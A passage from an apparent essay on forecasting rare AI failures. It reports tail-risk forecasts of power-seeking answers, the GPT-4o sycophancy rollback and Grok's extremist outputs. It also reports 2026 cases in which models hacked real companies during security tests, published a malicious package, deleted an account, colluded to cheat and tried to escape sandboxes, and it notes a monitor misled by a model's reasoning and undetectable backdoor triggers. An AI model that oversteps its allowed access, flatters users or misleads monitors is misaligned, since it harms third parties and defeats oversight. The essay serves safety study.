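Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. They also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. That method had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Both methods are coarse, but the one that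 ignores typical prompts forecast better on the same test.

They also had Claude write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely a model was to pick power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under each prompt. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had raised the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful.

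Small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 20,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 99% chance of at least one harmful answer, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. The method can also forecast this combined risk.

This is a macro-level forecast made without explaining why the model misbehaves. It assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would stop being true if attackers adapted to the model or customers found new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured, far short of the billions that a popular model receives. The method would probably fail on a backdoor, because if every ordinary prompt has an elicitation probability of practically zero and the trigger has one close to 1, the jump can't be predicted from the ten highest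 scores.

### A flattering update and a changed prompt

Real incidents can also test coarse descriptions, by showing whether a known disposition could have been used to predict what happened or only fits it afterwards. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

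This failure was not rare, and a single disposition, sycophancy, describes most of the complaints well. In the fine-tuning experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, flattery spread fairly evenly across subjects, so even a modest test might have caught it. OpenAI had discussed the risk but relied on other measures, including user approval, which is a poor check on flattery because people often like being flattered. The company's early assessment was that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Testing each change separately could therefore have missed their combined effect.

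Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, changed even faster. Late on 7 July 2025, an update added outdated instructions to its prompt, and over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI tested removing instructions to find the ones responsible. One encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

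xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder. If that is right, a disposition measured under the old instructions no longer described the product, although the weights were the same. The instructions themselves would have been a better guide. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had publicly told Grok over the preceding weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that Grok had always leaned further right than other chatbots. Someone who knew both facts could have predicted the direction of the change, but probably not how extreme it would be.

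An average across posts is also misleading, because the instruction about tone leads to polite replies in polite threads and hate speech in extremist ones. A test on typical posts might therefore have found no problem. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because Grok made some of its Nazi references without an extremist thread to prompt them.

### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four such cases. Each model was asked to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computers and told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

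- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system after its own target shut down. It stopped when it recognised a real company.
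- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, could not, and broke into an outside system.

Anthropic attributes the three cases it has studied in depth to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Its earlier reports had described milder forms of both, so these traits predicted the kind of failure, but Anthropic's pre-release audits did not predict how severe it would be. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

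Counted by transcript, the failures are extremely rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs, or one in 69 million. But most of the other transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the main conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The overall rate is a sum over situations:

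P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation).

Mythos 5 seems to have failed rarely because the situation was rare, not because it usually behaved well in that situation. Thinking of the situation in advance would have helped far more than running extra ordinary tests.

Even then, a result from one situation may not carry over to another. Anthropic also gave its models coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run:

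| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Both tests are meant to reveal recklessness, but the two rates correlate at only 0.22 across the eight models, and the correlation is slightly negative without Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 looks perfectly safe on one test and worse than most on the other. Anthropic cautions that the rates depend on details of its automated tester, which tried to provoke misbehaviour. In the hacking exercise, the models did severe harm only when they correctly believed that some part of the scenario was fake.

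Anthropic replayed parts of the real incidents with altered evidence. The results suggest that the models did similar things for different reasons, so a single recklessness score can't show which warning will stop each model. Opus 4.7 treated the company as real but assumed it had permission. More proof that the company was real barely changed how often it kept interacting with the company's system (69% before, 67% after), but a notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%. Mythos 5 repeatedly described everything as simulated. At the point where it committed to its plan, contrary evidence raised the share of replays in which it admitted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. It gave up that route only when told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet.

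A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when the model had just read it, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since. Predicting the model's next action would therefore require knowing what it had just been doing as well as how it generally behaves.

In one experiment, leaving out detail helped a monitor flag Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it didn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it did, because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. This doesn't show that leaving out the reasoning is better overall, since it might also lead to more false alarms.

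Meta's incident fits the company's earlier description of its model less well. In its safety and preparedness report on Muse Spark, Meta described low rates of deception, little reward hacking and less willingness to help with cyberattacks than comparable models. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Muse Spark then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Meta's report covers the first version of Muse Spark, which may not be the version involved in the incident. It also measured the model's willingness to help criminals, which is different from staying within the limits of a hacking exercise.

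Meta reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had examined. This finding might have served as a warning. Anthropic's incidents suggest that a model may act more recklessly because it mistakes the real world for a test. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models that recognise evaluations behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

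Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026 by guessing passwords or using credentials it found online. It stopped after identifying the companies as real, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google did not regard this as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases, treating them as closer to operational failures in July's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but it changed its mind after studying the transcripts further.

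Gemini's decision to stop is weak evidence of restraint. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

A description of a single model can also miss what several models do together. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The two models helped each other through an internal message board. In Anthropic's simplified simulation, none of the ordinary Claude models carried out a similar attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. A habit of cheating during training may therefore be a useful warning sign.

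### The limits of case reports

The public knows only about the incidents that someone found and disclosed. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that its model's hacks did not require public disclosure, and confirmed them in September, four months after they happened. Nobody can work out from such a sample how often models hack other companies or which developer's models are safest. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its first three cases "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

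The cases also aren't independent. Sabin reports that the same security problems at one testing company, Irregular, led to the Google incident and similar ones at other developers. But those problems don't explain a separate test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

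Hindsight is also a problem, because almost any break-in can be called "reckless" after it happens. We can credit a disposition with predicting failures only if someone measured it beforehand and it distinguished the models that later failed from those that didn't. The replays and simulations come closer to meeting this standard than the incidents do. But the developers mostly investigated their own models, and Anthropic has asked METR, an outside evaluation organisation, to examine its cases independently.

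### Bounding the effect of discarded detail

None of these methods guarantees that details omitted from a coarse description can't cause a disaster. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to obtain such guarantees from renormalisation, which physicists use to identify which details of a system still matter at larger scales.

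Renormalisation repeats two steps. One combines small parts into larger ones, and the other rescales the result so that it is comparable with what came before. Take a long list of independent random numbers that all have the same distribution. Add them in pairs and divide each sum by √2:

| Property of the distribution | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Multiplied by √2 | Multiplied by 32 |
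| Variance | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | Divided by √2 | Divided by 32 |

Physicists call a property relevant if it grows, marginal if it stays the same and irrelevant if it shrinks. If the variance is finite, the distribution approaches a bell curve whatever its original shape, so the mean and variance are eventually enough to describe the distribution.

An "irrelevant" property can still matter after many rounds of coarse-graining if it starts out large. Suppose each number is 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. The variance is about 1 and the skewness about 1,000. After ten rounds, each remaining number combines 1,024 of the originals, and the skewness is still about 31. There is a 0.1% chance that one of those originals was 1,000, which puts the result 31 standard deviations above the mean. The coarse description, a bell curve with the same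 mean and variance, gets better with each round, but after ten it still gives this result a probability below one in 10²⁰⁰.

For neural networks, Greenspan and colleagues want a procedure that starts with a set of features, a scale below which to discard detail, and a behaviour to preserve. Sparse autoencoders give a rough idea of what changing the scale could mean, since a larger one may split a "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein and Turing. The procedure should produce a smaller set of features and a guarantee that, for any disturbance confined to the discarded ones,

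|change in the behaviour| ≤ ε.

They call this property separation of scales. It resembles closure, which co-author Rosas has studied, but the bound would cover the worst case instead of an average. If ε were small enough for a behaviour such as deception, an auditor could safely ignore the discarded features.

This is a research programme, and Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous results first in toy models. Physical systems have an obvious scale, such as distance, and each part mostly affects its neighbours. A neural network has several possible scales and no agreed way to decide which parts are close together. Greenspan and colleagues also think a probabilistic bound is more achievable than a strict one. Such a bound would help with rare failures only if the permitted chance of an exception were tiny.

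Choosing what to discard is also hard. Discarding the lowest-variance directions in the activations, a natural choice, would remove a backdoor's rarely active trigger, even if it completely controlled the model's behaviour. A direction that is 0 on almost every input and 100 on one in a million has a variance of only 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that alternates between −1 and 1. Greenspan and colleagues define relevance by a feature's effect on behaviour, which avoids this mistake in principle, but someone would have to measure that effect at values that ordinary inputs almost never produce.

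### Computational irreducibility

Useful shortcuts of this kind may not exist. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can predict its later states with much less work than running it step by step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without simulating every day in between, so its orbit is reducible. Conway's Game of Life is irreducible in general. People have built working computers out of its patterns, so a method that could always tell whether a pattern will die out could also tell whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem), which is impossible.

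Some critics of bottom-up interpretability argue that advanced AI agents will be irreducible, much as brains and ecosystems seem to be. If so, no analysis of an agent's internals could replace running it in an environment as the most efficient way to learn what it will do there. Coarse models might still make limited predictions. An ecologist, for example, may be able to forecast the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. This is discouraging for AI safety, because predicting a rare failure is more like predicting which tree will fill the gap than forecasting the mix of species.

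The argument is weaker as a proof that prediction is impossible. The Game of Life result rules out a method that can predict every pattern, but many patterns are easy to predict, such as a glider on an empty board. Nobody has shown whether trained networks resemble the easy patterns or the hard ones. Running a network on one prompt takes little compute, but there are too many prompts to test them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens each. Long tasks add more possible inputs because each action changes what the agent sees next, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in its incident.

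A bound can also be much easier to establish than a forecast. Nobody needs to predict a pattern in the Game of Life to know that it can't spread faster than one cell per step. Similarly, an agent with no connection to the outside world can't publish a software package, whatever it does. The people who ran the 2026 tests relied on such a bound, but the models could in fact reach the internet.
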